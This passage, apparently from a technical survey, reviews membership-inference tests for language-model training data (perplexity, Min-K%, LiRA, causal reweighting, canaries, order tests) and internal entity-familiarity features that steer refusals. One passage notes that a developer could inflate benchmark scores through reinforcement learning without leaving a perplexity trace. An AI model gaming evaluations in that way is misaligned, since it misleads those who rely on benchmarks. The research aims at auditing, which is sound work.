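A perplexity threshold of 10 wrongly classifies the letter as a member and the news report as a non-member. A threshold of −0.1 for the difference classifies both correctly, because the letter has low perplexity under any model, while the report has lower perplexity only under the model that trained on it.

The example assumes 16 copies, which makes the report easier to detect. With a single copy, the difference for the report would be about −0.02, and two models can easily differ by more than that on a text that neither has seen. The reference model may also have trained on the report, in which case the difference would disappear.

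Another correction needs no second model. It divides by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings:

score = average surprisal / compressed size in bytes

A repetitive text compresses well, so the division raises its score and marks it as less likely to be a member. But zlib detects only repetition within the text, so it hardly compresses a stock phrase that occurs once in a letter. The formula also divides an average by a total. If one text is twice as long as another and equally predictable, its score is about half as high, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

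Min-K% ignores the easy tokens altogether:

score = average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

Researchers often set k to 20. They reason that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, which become less surprising after training on the text. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a surprisal of 0.5 and two with surprisals of 6 and 8. A second text has ten tokens, each with a surprisal of 1.8. Both have a perplexity of 6.0, but their Min-20% scores are −7 and −1.8, so the second is more likely to have been in the training data. However, an unseen text in plain language with no names also lacks surprising words.

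A refinement, Min-K%++, first adjusts each token for the model's other options at that position:

adjusted score of a token = (its log-probability − mean log-probability) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation cover all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. The text's score is the average of the lowest k% of these adjusted values.

### Near-chance results on Pythia

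Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores on Pythia models. They took member passages from the Pile's training set and non-member passages from its test set, so both came from the same sources, and cut each passage to at most 200 words. The table shows AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the deduplicated Pile.

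| Source | Surprisal alone | Reference model | Compressed size | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.512 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 | 0.495 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 | 0.683 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 | 0.521 |

Subtracting a reference model's loss helped most, but the test was still close to random guessing. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found most of them poor. A good reference model needs similar training data that excludes the texts in question. Such a model is hard to find because developers who collect text from the web end up with much of the same material.

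Membership is hard to detect partly because models train on so much text, and on most of it only about once. In models trained on several passes over their data, AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. A non-member may also consist largely of text that appears in the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member occurred somewhere in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in a non-member biomedical paper.

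The overlap was highest for computer code, at 76.9%, yet the scores worked best there, so overlap can't explain the whole pattern. The scores may have worked better on code because removing duplicates changed the test set. If developers discard test files that closely match training files, the remaining test files are more unusual, and even a model trained on neither group will predict them less accurately than the training files.

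Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many of them used test sets such as WikiMIA, whose members are old Wikipedia articles and whose non-members are articles about events after the models' training. Duan and colleagues attribute the high AUCs largely to this difference in dates. An article about a recent event contains names and phrases that were rare or unknown when the model was trained, so its perplexity would be higher than that of an old article even if neither was in the training data.

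They also changed a small fraction of the tokens in real members. The tests then classified these texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did true non-members. That is the wrong answer for someone worried about a leaked medical record, because a copy with a few changed words reveals almost as much as the original.

### Thousands of reference models

The results on Pythia did not settle whether the scores were too crude or whether a single text affects a model too little to detect. To address this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a much more powerful test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text.

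For each experiment they started from a fixed pool of documents and trained every model on a different random half of it. Members and non-members were therefore matched by design. About half of the reference models had trained on any given document and half had not, which gives two distributions of surprisal for the same document. The test, LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), compares them:

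score = likelihood of the observed surprisal if the model trained on the document / likelihood if it did not

Suppose a document's average surprisal is 3.02 in models that trained on it and 3.04 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. If its surprisal in the tested model is 3.01, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. If the document was equally likely beforehand to be in or out of the training data, there is now a 73% chance that it was in. An ordinary threshold could not use a difference this small, because it compares the document's surprisal with that of other documents, rather than with the same document's surprisal in other models.

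Adding reference models improved the test, but with diminishing returns. Going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so the team used 128. They trained each model for one pass through its data, with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that, according to a well-known rule, gives the best model for a given amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
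| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1.018 billion | 0.553 |

No model reached 0.7. The team had expected similar results at every model size because the amount of data grew in proportion. They could not fully explain the variation. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to test.

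Repeating the training data raised the AUC. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full training set. When the researchers trained the same design for two passes over half of the data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC was 0.744. Ten passes over the full set raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. However, the second pass did not significantly improve detection at very low false-positive rates, which matter most to someone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a particular text.

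AUC also depended on the amount of data. For the 140-million-parameter model, it peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets. Many current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Texts that appear only once in its training data may therefore be harder to detect than those in this study, although its greater size could make them easier to detect.

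Success also varied between documents. Longer documents and those the model saw late in training were easier to detect. For many documents, the chance of a correct answer was close to a half, and the order of the training data could determine whether it was above or below a half.

Hayes and colleagues then looked at the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores for the 140-million-parameter model and found that 287 were not members. The scores also did not correlate with extraction, meaning whether the model could reproduce a document's next 50 tokens from its first 50. For the member easiest to extract, someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. A text's membership can therefore be detectable even when the model would almost never reproduce the text.

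This is close to the best any surprisal-based test could do, because the researchers knew the training method and the pool of documents. An outsider knows neither and could not afford to train 128 copies of a large commercial model.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods often report much higher AUCs, but the figures depend heavily on whether members and non-members were comparable.

Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, adjust surprisal for entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens:

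score = average of (surprisal − 0.5 × entropy), over the first occurrence of each token

Suppose two tokens both have a surprisal of 1, but the entropy is 0.8 for the first and 3 for the second. Their contributions are 0.6 and −0.5. The second is stronger evidence of membership because the model gave the actual token a high probability even though many others were plausible. Counting only each token's first occurrence prevents repetition within a text from lowering its score. The method's name comes from physics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy.

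The table compares the method's average AUC with that of plain perplexity.

| Test set | Members and non-members | Perplexity | Free-energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Older and newer texts | 0.645 | 0.696 |
| StackMIAsub (questions and answers) | Older and newer texts | 0.589 | 0.628 |
| MIMIR (the Pile) | Training and test texts from the same sources | 0.591 | 0.600 |

In MIMIR, the test set that Duan and colleagues built, computer code again scores far higher than the other sources, and without code both averages fall to about 0.56. Most of the method's advantage therefore comes from comparisons that also involve a difference in dates. Ke and colleagues ran one properly randomised test, training GPT-Neo on 56 of 111 short texts. After eight passes, the new score had an AUC about 0.03 higher than surprisal alone. That supports the idea behind the correction, but the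 sample is small and few texts get eight concentrated passes in pretraining.

*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to the model's parameters. A familiar text should need smaller and more concentrated adjustments. A small classifier is trained on measures of the gradients' size, position and concentration, using texts labelled as in or not in the training data. The method requires full access to the model.

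Across five models, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.96 on WikiMIA and 0.99 on BookMIA, which compares famous older books with books published after 2023. Neither set is matched, so a classifier trained on them can simply learn to tell old texts from new ones. When the researchers trained it on WikiMIA and tested it on a set of scientific papers, or the reverse, the AUC fell to between 0.66 and 0.68. On same-source texts from the Pile, the AUC was 0.57 to 0.59 for general web pages and 0.63 to 0.65 for Wikipedia.

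Two other results from the study suggest that the texts themselves differ. On BookMIA, perplexity had an AUC of 0.22 to 0.29 for three of the models, so the older books were usually harder to predict than the new ones. The gradient method reached 0.95 on the Pile's mathematics problems with LLaMA 7B, although Meta did not train that model on the Pile's training split. The labels are therefore a poor guide to what LLaMA had seen, and the classifier was probably detecting some other difference between the two groups.

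For n-gram coverage, the test described earlier that needs only generated text, the score of each continuation is

coverage = tokens of the real continuation that lie in a shared run of at least L tokens / all tokens of the real continuation

If the real continuation has 50 tokens and the generated one shares runs of 8 and 12 tokens with it, coverage is 0.4 when L is 5. The final score can be the highest coverage among all the attempts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* reports an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for an earlier method that also needs only text. The two sets of texts in WikiMIA, too, differ in date. The paper also introduces a harder dataset made from old and new versions of the same articles, which removes the difference in topic but not in time.

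### Matched texts from a full post-training run

The most realistic matched test so far concerns the training that follows pretraining. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, put Olmo 3 7B through instruction tuning on 2.15 million examples, preference training on 260,000 and reinforcement learning on 170,000. At each stage they tested 250 members and 250 randomly withheld non-members for each of four kinds of task. Min-K%++ had the best overall average, at 0.529. Averaging its results by stage gives:

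| Stage | Perplexity | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| Preference training | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.491 |

Instruction tuning directly raises the probability of the example answers, which lowers their perplexity. Preference training only needs to make the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model writes itself and does not train it to predict the wording of the question.

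To check the matching, the team trained nine classifiers on the texts alone, without using the model. The best classifier for each task averaged 0.52 to 0.53, about as high as the best detection method. Choosing the best of nine slightly inflates that figure, but the comparison shows that the detection methods added little.

Detection looked much better in smaller experiments. After five passes over only 10,000 examples, Min-K% averaged 0.80. With 100,000 examples it fell to 0.50, but subtracting a reference model raised it to about 0.73. Base models from other developers worked as well for this as the true base model. In the full run, a reference model added at most 0.02.

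Zhang, Liu and Wei also used perplexity to compare pairs of groups where neither group was in the training data. Perplexity separated programming tasks from general questions with an AUC of 0.908. If researchers had wrongly labeled one of these groups as training data, they would have reported that perplexity was excellent at detecting membership.

### Measuring the effect of a mismatch

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients who take a drug differ from those who do not. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from medical research to training data, with inclusion in the training set as the treatment and the membership score as the outcome.

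In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M on half of a set of press statement titles from the Biden White House. Surprisal distinguished these titles from the other half, a matched comparison, with an AUC of about 0.6. The AUC rose above 0.95 when the comparison titles came from the second Trump administration, so most of the apparent success came from the difference in language between the two administrations.

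To correct for this, the team trained a classifier to estimate π, the probability that a text is a member judging by its content alone. They then gave each non-member the weight

weight = π / (1 − π)

A non-member with π = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with π = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, so the comparison relies mainly on non-members that resemble members. The corrected AUC for the mismatched titles was again about 0.6.

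The team applied the same correction to Pythia-12B and six parts of the Pile. For scientific papers, biomedical papers and code, it removed most of the apparent signal. Even and colleagues attribute the original mismatch to removing duplicates. This explanation fits the odd results for code in the other studies.

The correction works only if the two groups overlap. If every non-member mentions events from after the training cutoff, none of them resembles a member, and no weighting can make the comparison fair. At π = 0.99, a single text would count 99 times.

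### Why whole datasets are easier to test

A difference too small to classify one text can still show up in an average over many. With n members and n matched non-members, the gap between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

z = d√n / (σ√2)

With the earlier figures, d = 0.022 and σ = 0.5, the AUC for single texts is 0.512. With 10,000 texts in each group, z is about 3.1, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand tests. If a reference model cuts σ to 0.1, 400 texts in each group give the same z. Banaei and colleagues could measure the effect of a single exposure because they averaged over thousands of pairs.

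This makes the method promising for a newspaper or publisher with thousands of documents. But if the comparison texts are slightly harder to predict for some other reason, averaging over more documents only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. For example, a newspaper could compare its published articles with unpublished ones from the same months, but editors may have rejected the unpublished ones because they were less clearly written.

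A positive result also applies only to the collection. It doesn't show that any particular article was in the training data.

### Proof and false positives

Accusing a developer of training a model on a particular text requires a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would give the same result if the model had never trained on the text. Nobody outside the developer can measure this rate directly for an ordinary document, because that would require versions of the same model trained without it. Scores on other documents are only a substitute, since they may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

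Randomly planted text avoids the problem. Suppose a website owner generates a million random codes in the same format, picks one by lot and publishes it. If a model never trained on the site, the published code is no more likely than any other to have a high probability, so

chance of ranking r-th or better = r / number of candidates

If the code ranks 100th out of a million, the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000. The exposure score from *The Secret Sharer* expresses this rate on a logarithmic scale. If the model has not seen the code, the chance of an exposure of at least e is 2⁻ᵉ.

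The same principle works for ordinary prose. An author could write 100 pairs of similar paragraphs and publish one from each pair, chosen by coin toss. If a model was not trained on the published paragraphs, there is only about a 3% chance that they will have the lower surprisal in at least 60 pairs. Even and colleagues point out that in such designs all the included texts influence the same model and so affect each other's scores, but they show that this matters little if no single text changes the model much.

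Random codes have to be planted before training, so they can't help with books and articles that are already published. The developer's filters may also remove them. A code that appears only once may have too small an effect on the model to detect, so a negative result is not evidence that the developer didn't train on the site.

Order tests work for some existing files. If a list has no natural order, a model that has never seen it should have no preference for the published order over any other. A researcher shuffles the list many times, calculates the log-probability of each version, and finds

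false-positive rate = (1 + shuffled versions at least as probable as the published one) / (1 + all shuffled versions)

If a model assigns lower perplexity to the published order of a list than to all 999 shuffled versions, the chance of that result is 1 in 1,000 for a model that has not seen the list in that order. The difficulty of the items does not matter, because every version contains the same ones. But the test fails if the list runs from easy to hard or groups similar items together, since a model might then assign lower perplexity to the published order without having seen it. The test also misses a list whose items the developer shuffled before training.

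A model's ability to reproduce a long passage word for word might also show that the passage was in its training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* mentions an argument that such output could provide proof with a controlled false-positive rate. This method covers only the small part of the training data that a model can recite, and near-copies can still make it unclear which document was the source.

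### Leaked benchmark questions

Perplexity can help find test questions that leaked into the training data, but a low value for a single question is weak evidence of a leak, because exam questions follow fixed formats and many ask about well-known facts in standard wording. It is better to compare the old questions with new ones that the same people wrote to the same rules after the model's training ended. If the old questions are clearly more predictable on average, a leak is one explanation, but the writers' style or choice of topics may also have changed.

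Order tests suit many benchmarks because they are public files whose questions are often in an arbitrary order. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can also shuffle the answer options within each question. Both tests rely on traces of the published file, so they can miss questions that reached the training data one at a time through discussions or paraphrases.

In *Hubble*, surprisal barely revealed exam questions inserted only once, so a normal perplexity is poor evidence that a benchmark is clean.

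Perplexity is even weaker evidence if the leak came during reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* found that perplexity could not distinguish the questions a model had trained on at that stage from those it had not. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on benchmark questions by rewarding it for solving them, without making their wording noticeably more predictable to the model.

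## Do signals inside the model measure exposure better?

Measurements taken inside a model can be better than the probability of a correct answer at estimating how often a name occurred in the training data. But the evidence covers names and simple facts, not whole passages. The measurements also depend on what the model has learned about a subject and how recently it trained on that subject.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the model's layers update one after another. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Perplexity uses only those probabilities, so it misses any information in earlier activations that doesn't show up in the output. Reading the activations requires the model's weights but not its training data.

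### A fact as a linear map

When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the activations for the name pass through many layers before they produce the answer. For some kinds of fact, one simple formula gives nearly the same result as all those layers:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s stands for the activations at the name in a middle layer, and o for the final activations, which produce "trumpet". W is a grid of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a fixed list of numbers added to the product. Researchers estimate both from a few examples by measuring how small changes in s alter o. Together, W and b form a linear relational embedding. The embedding is good if the same W and b also work for other musicians, for instance by mapping Cat Stevens to "guitar".

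In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted one such map for each of 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a person's mother. They judged the maps mainly by causality, the share of attempted edits that change the model's answer as intended. For example, to change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, they run the map backwards to find which change to s should produce "guitar", make that change, and check what the model now predicts.

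They then counted how often each subject and its answer occurred in the same training sequence, searching about 2 trillion tokens of the training data for Ai2's OLMo models. In OLMo 7B, a relation's causality correlated at 0.82 with its average co-occurrence count. The correlations with separate counts of subjects and answers were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59.

Causality was typically above 0.9 once the subjects and answers of a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The threshold was similar at early and late OLMo checkpoints, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the stage of training.

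A model can also learn facts that no such map captures. With a few solved examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so they can't say whether frequency itself produces good maps.

### Estimating counts from the maps

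If frequent facts have better maps, the quality of a map might help estimate how often a fact appeared in training data that nobody can search. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer. The other added causality and measures of how well the map reproduced the language model's own answers.

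The forest with the map measures predicted the answer term's count to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time on kinds of fact it had not been fitted to. The forest without them barely beat guessing the average count. The mean errors on a logarithmic scale correspond to factors of about 8 with the map measures and 67 without.

The method would be most useful for a model with public weights and private training data. To imitate that case, the team fitted the forest on one model and tested it on another, adjusting for the amount of training data. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

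| Count to estimate | Model tested | Map measures | Log-probability and accuracy | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer term | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Answer term | OLMo 7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and answer together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and answer together | OLMo 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The advantage for answer terms is clear on GPT-J but small on OLMo, where the results also varied by about 0.12. The high scores for co-occurrence are misleading because most of those counts lie close to the average. Guessing the average is already right more than half the time, and on OLMo the map measures did no better. The maps therefore hardly help to estimate how often two terms occurred together, even though co-occurrence was the count that best matched causality across whole relations.

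Single estimates can also be far off. These come from the forest fitted on OLMo and tested on GPT-J:

| Fact | Answer term | Estimated count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Language of Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Mother of Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Mother of Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |
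| Constellation of Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

The number of times "Princess Diana" appears in the Pile is fixed, but the two estimates of it differ by a factor of 44 depending on which son the prompt names. A researcher who used only the Prince Harry prompt would conclude that the training data hardly mentioned her.

### The log-probability of an answer is not the perplexity of a passage

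This comparison does not show that internal signals are better than perplexity, because Merullo and colleagues never measured the perplexity of a passage. They used the log-probability of a correct answer after a prompt with several solved examples. In the ideal model described earlier, which reproduces the training counts exactly, and leaving those examples aside, that probability would be

P(trumpet | Miles Davis plays the) = C(Miles Davis plays the trumpet) / C(Miles Davis plays the)

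The total count of "trumpet" does not appear in this formula. If "trumpet" followed nine of ten occurrences of "Miles Davis plays the", its probability would be 0.9 whether the rest of the data contained the word a thousand times or ten million times. The probability of an answer is therefore unlikely to be a good guide to how common that answer is.

A fairer comparison would use the term's average surprisal across many ordinary sentences, since the surprisal of single words follows their counts to some extent. For a passage, the comparison would have to be reversed, because the maps don't apply to most text. A map requires a subject, a relation and a known answer, and a prompt such as "What is this piece of news regarding?" has none of these.

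### Features for known and unknown names

Other researchers have looked for signals that respond to a name itself, before the model answers any question about it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many features, with only a few active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

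They asked Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the names in between. For each feature, they then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and the reverse to find features for unknown names. The best known-name feature responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best unknown-name feature responded to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and "20 Angry Men". Each worked for all four types of name.

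The team also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and features for known names less often, as expected if the features depend on exposure. But the models also had no facts about the new songs, so the test can't separate exposure from knowledge.

### How a familiar name can have high perplexity

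Perplexity measures how well the model predicted each token of a name before reading it. A familiarity feature measures the model's response after reading the whole name. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with a real film title and a made-up one:

| Title | Surprisal of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "12 Angry Men" | 8, 3, 0.1 | 40.4 |
| "The Man in the Orange House" | 1.5, 3, 1, 0.3, 7, 2 | 11.8 |

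The made-up title has much lower perplexity because it consists mostly of common words in a common order. The real title begins with a number that is hard to predict from the context. But after processing all three words of the real title, the model's activations can reflect what the model learned about the film in training, and a good familiarity feature would activate only for that title.

This makes familiarity features better suited than perplexity to rare but well-documented names. But they respond to a text's subject and provide little information about its wording. A paragraph about LeBron James could activate the known-name feature even if nobody had ever written anything like it, so the feature could not replace perplexity as a measure of how common a prompt's phrasing is.

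### Changing the features changes refusals

If a model uses these features, changing them should change what it does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined some and invented answers to others. Strongly increasing the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every question. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which suggests that chat training reused a signal from pretraining.

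*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described how such a signal might work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The method replaces parts of the model with more interpretable features and traces how these affect one another. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default in conversations with users. Features for known names and known answers suppressed them.

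The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it answered with an apology for having no record of him. When they increased the known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they reduced those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism may explain some errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Substantially reducing them made the model refuse to answer. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the answer.

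Increasing the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although Lindsey and colleagues had predicted that it would be. They also had to use changes that were large compared with the features' normal values, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Weak effects at normal values

A large enough change to a feature might affect a model in ways that the feature's normal variation never does. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with the two features from Gemma 2 2B. On 800 names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUC of 0.745. Strongly increasing the unknown-name feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

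But when they set that feature near the top of its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they set it at the same token to the extreme value the earlier method reached, the share rose by 12 points.

Another of their tests used two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model answered 11.2 percentage points more questions correctly with the common name than with the rare one. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly closing the gap. Copying only the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so this feature carried almost none of the useful information in the activations.

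*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with questions about real and invented places, people and events. A simple classifier trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations separated the two groups perfectly. Yet adding the average difference between the groups' activations to the model's activations made it refuse less often and invent more answers.

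Odd spelling may explain part of the perfect separation, because invented names such as "Norlandia" can look unusual. The size of a name's activations before the first layer identified the right group 83% of the time. But one component of the model also separated common from obscure real subjects, with an AUC of 0.993, so the signal probably reflects more than odd spelling.

These results weaken the claim that the model relies on particular features to either answer or refuse. They matter less for measuring exposure, because a feature that has little effect on refusals could still track how often a name occurred in the training data.

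### Exposure, knowledge or confidence?

Ferrando and colleagues classified names as known based on whether the model answered correctly, not on how often the names appeared in the training data, so the features they found could reflect exposure, knowledge or confidence. Separating these requires cases where they differ.

Small models provide such cases because they can recognise a name without having learned much about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A classifier trained on their activations separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size. But the smallest model gave five correct answers in a row for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19.

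The grading was strict, and a more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Under both standards, knowledge grew with model size while the familiarity signal was already close to its maximum. The models refused or hedged in only 3 of 2,520 answers about athletes, so a model does not necessarily act on a clear signal.

Confidence in an answer also seems partly separate from familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information and predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.732. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed that familiarity is a poor guide to correctness because a model may, for example, wrongly answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago when the two names often occur together.

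They identified such errors by blocking information from the subject's name and checking whether the prediction changed a lot. In Llama 3 8B, existing methods had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 at telling these errors from correct answers, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that depended less on the name. These hard-to-detect errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. The activations seem to show whether the model is using something it learned about the subject, true or not.

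The evidence about exposure itself is less direct, because most of these studies use popularity instead of training-data counts. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) compared familiarity scores for 1,200 Polish people and cities with the page views of their Polish Wikipedia articles. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in seven models adapted to Polish, and at most 0.11 in five Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models.

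Further pretraining on Polish text raised the correlation with page views from 0.10 to 0.28 in a version of Mistral NeMo 12B and from 0.19 to 0.36 in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The page views were the same in each comparison, so the change must come from the models. This is consistent with the score reflecting exposure. But Polish text also teaches a model facts about these people and cities, and page views measure readers' interest, which only roughly tracks how often a name occurs in training data.

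Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, controlled exposure. They gave 16,000 famous people random aliases, so that nothing from pretraining could identify them, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six groups of aliases in turn. Afterwards, the groups' average activations lay along a line in the order the model had been trained on them. A classifier could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases the classifier had not been trained on.

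Aliases that the model had not yet trained on lay at one end of the line, and those it had trained on most recently lay at the other. Differences in surprisal, activation size and the model's confidence did not fully explain this result, so the activations held information about training that perplexity would miss.

However, a group's position on the line depended on both how often and how recently the model was trained on it. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further towards the recent end, and so did training on an old group again. A name that occurred many times early in training could therefore end up in the same place as one that occurred a few times near the end.
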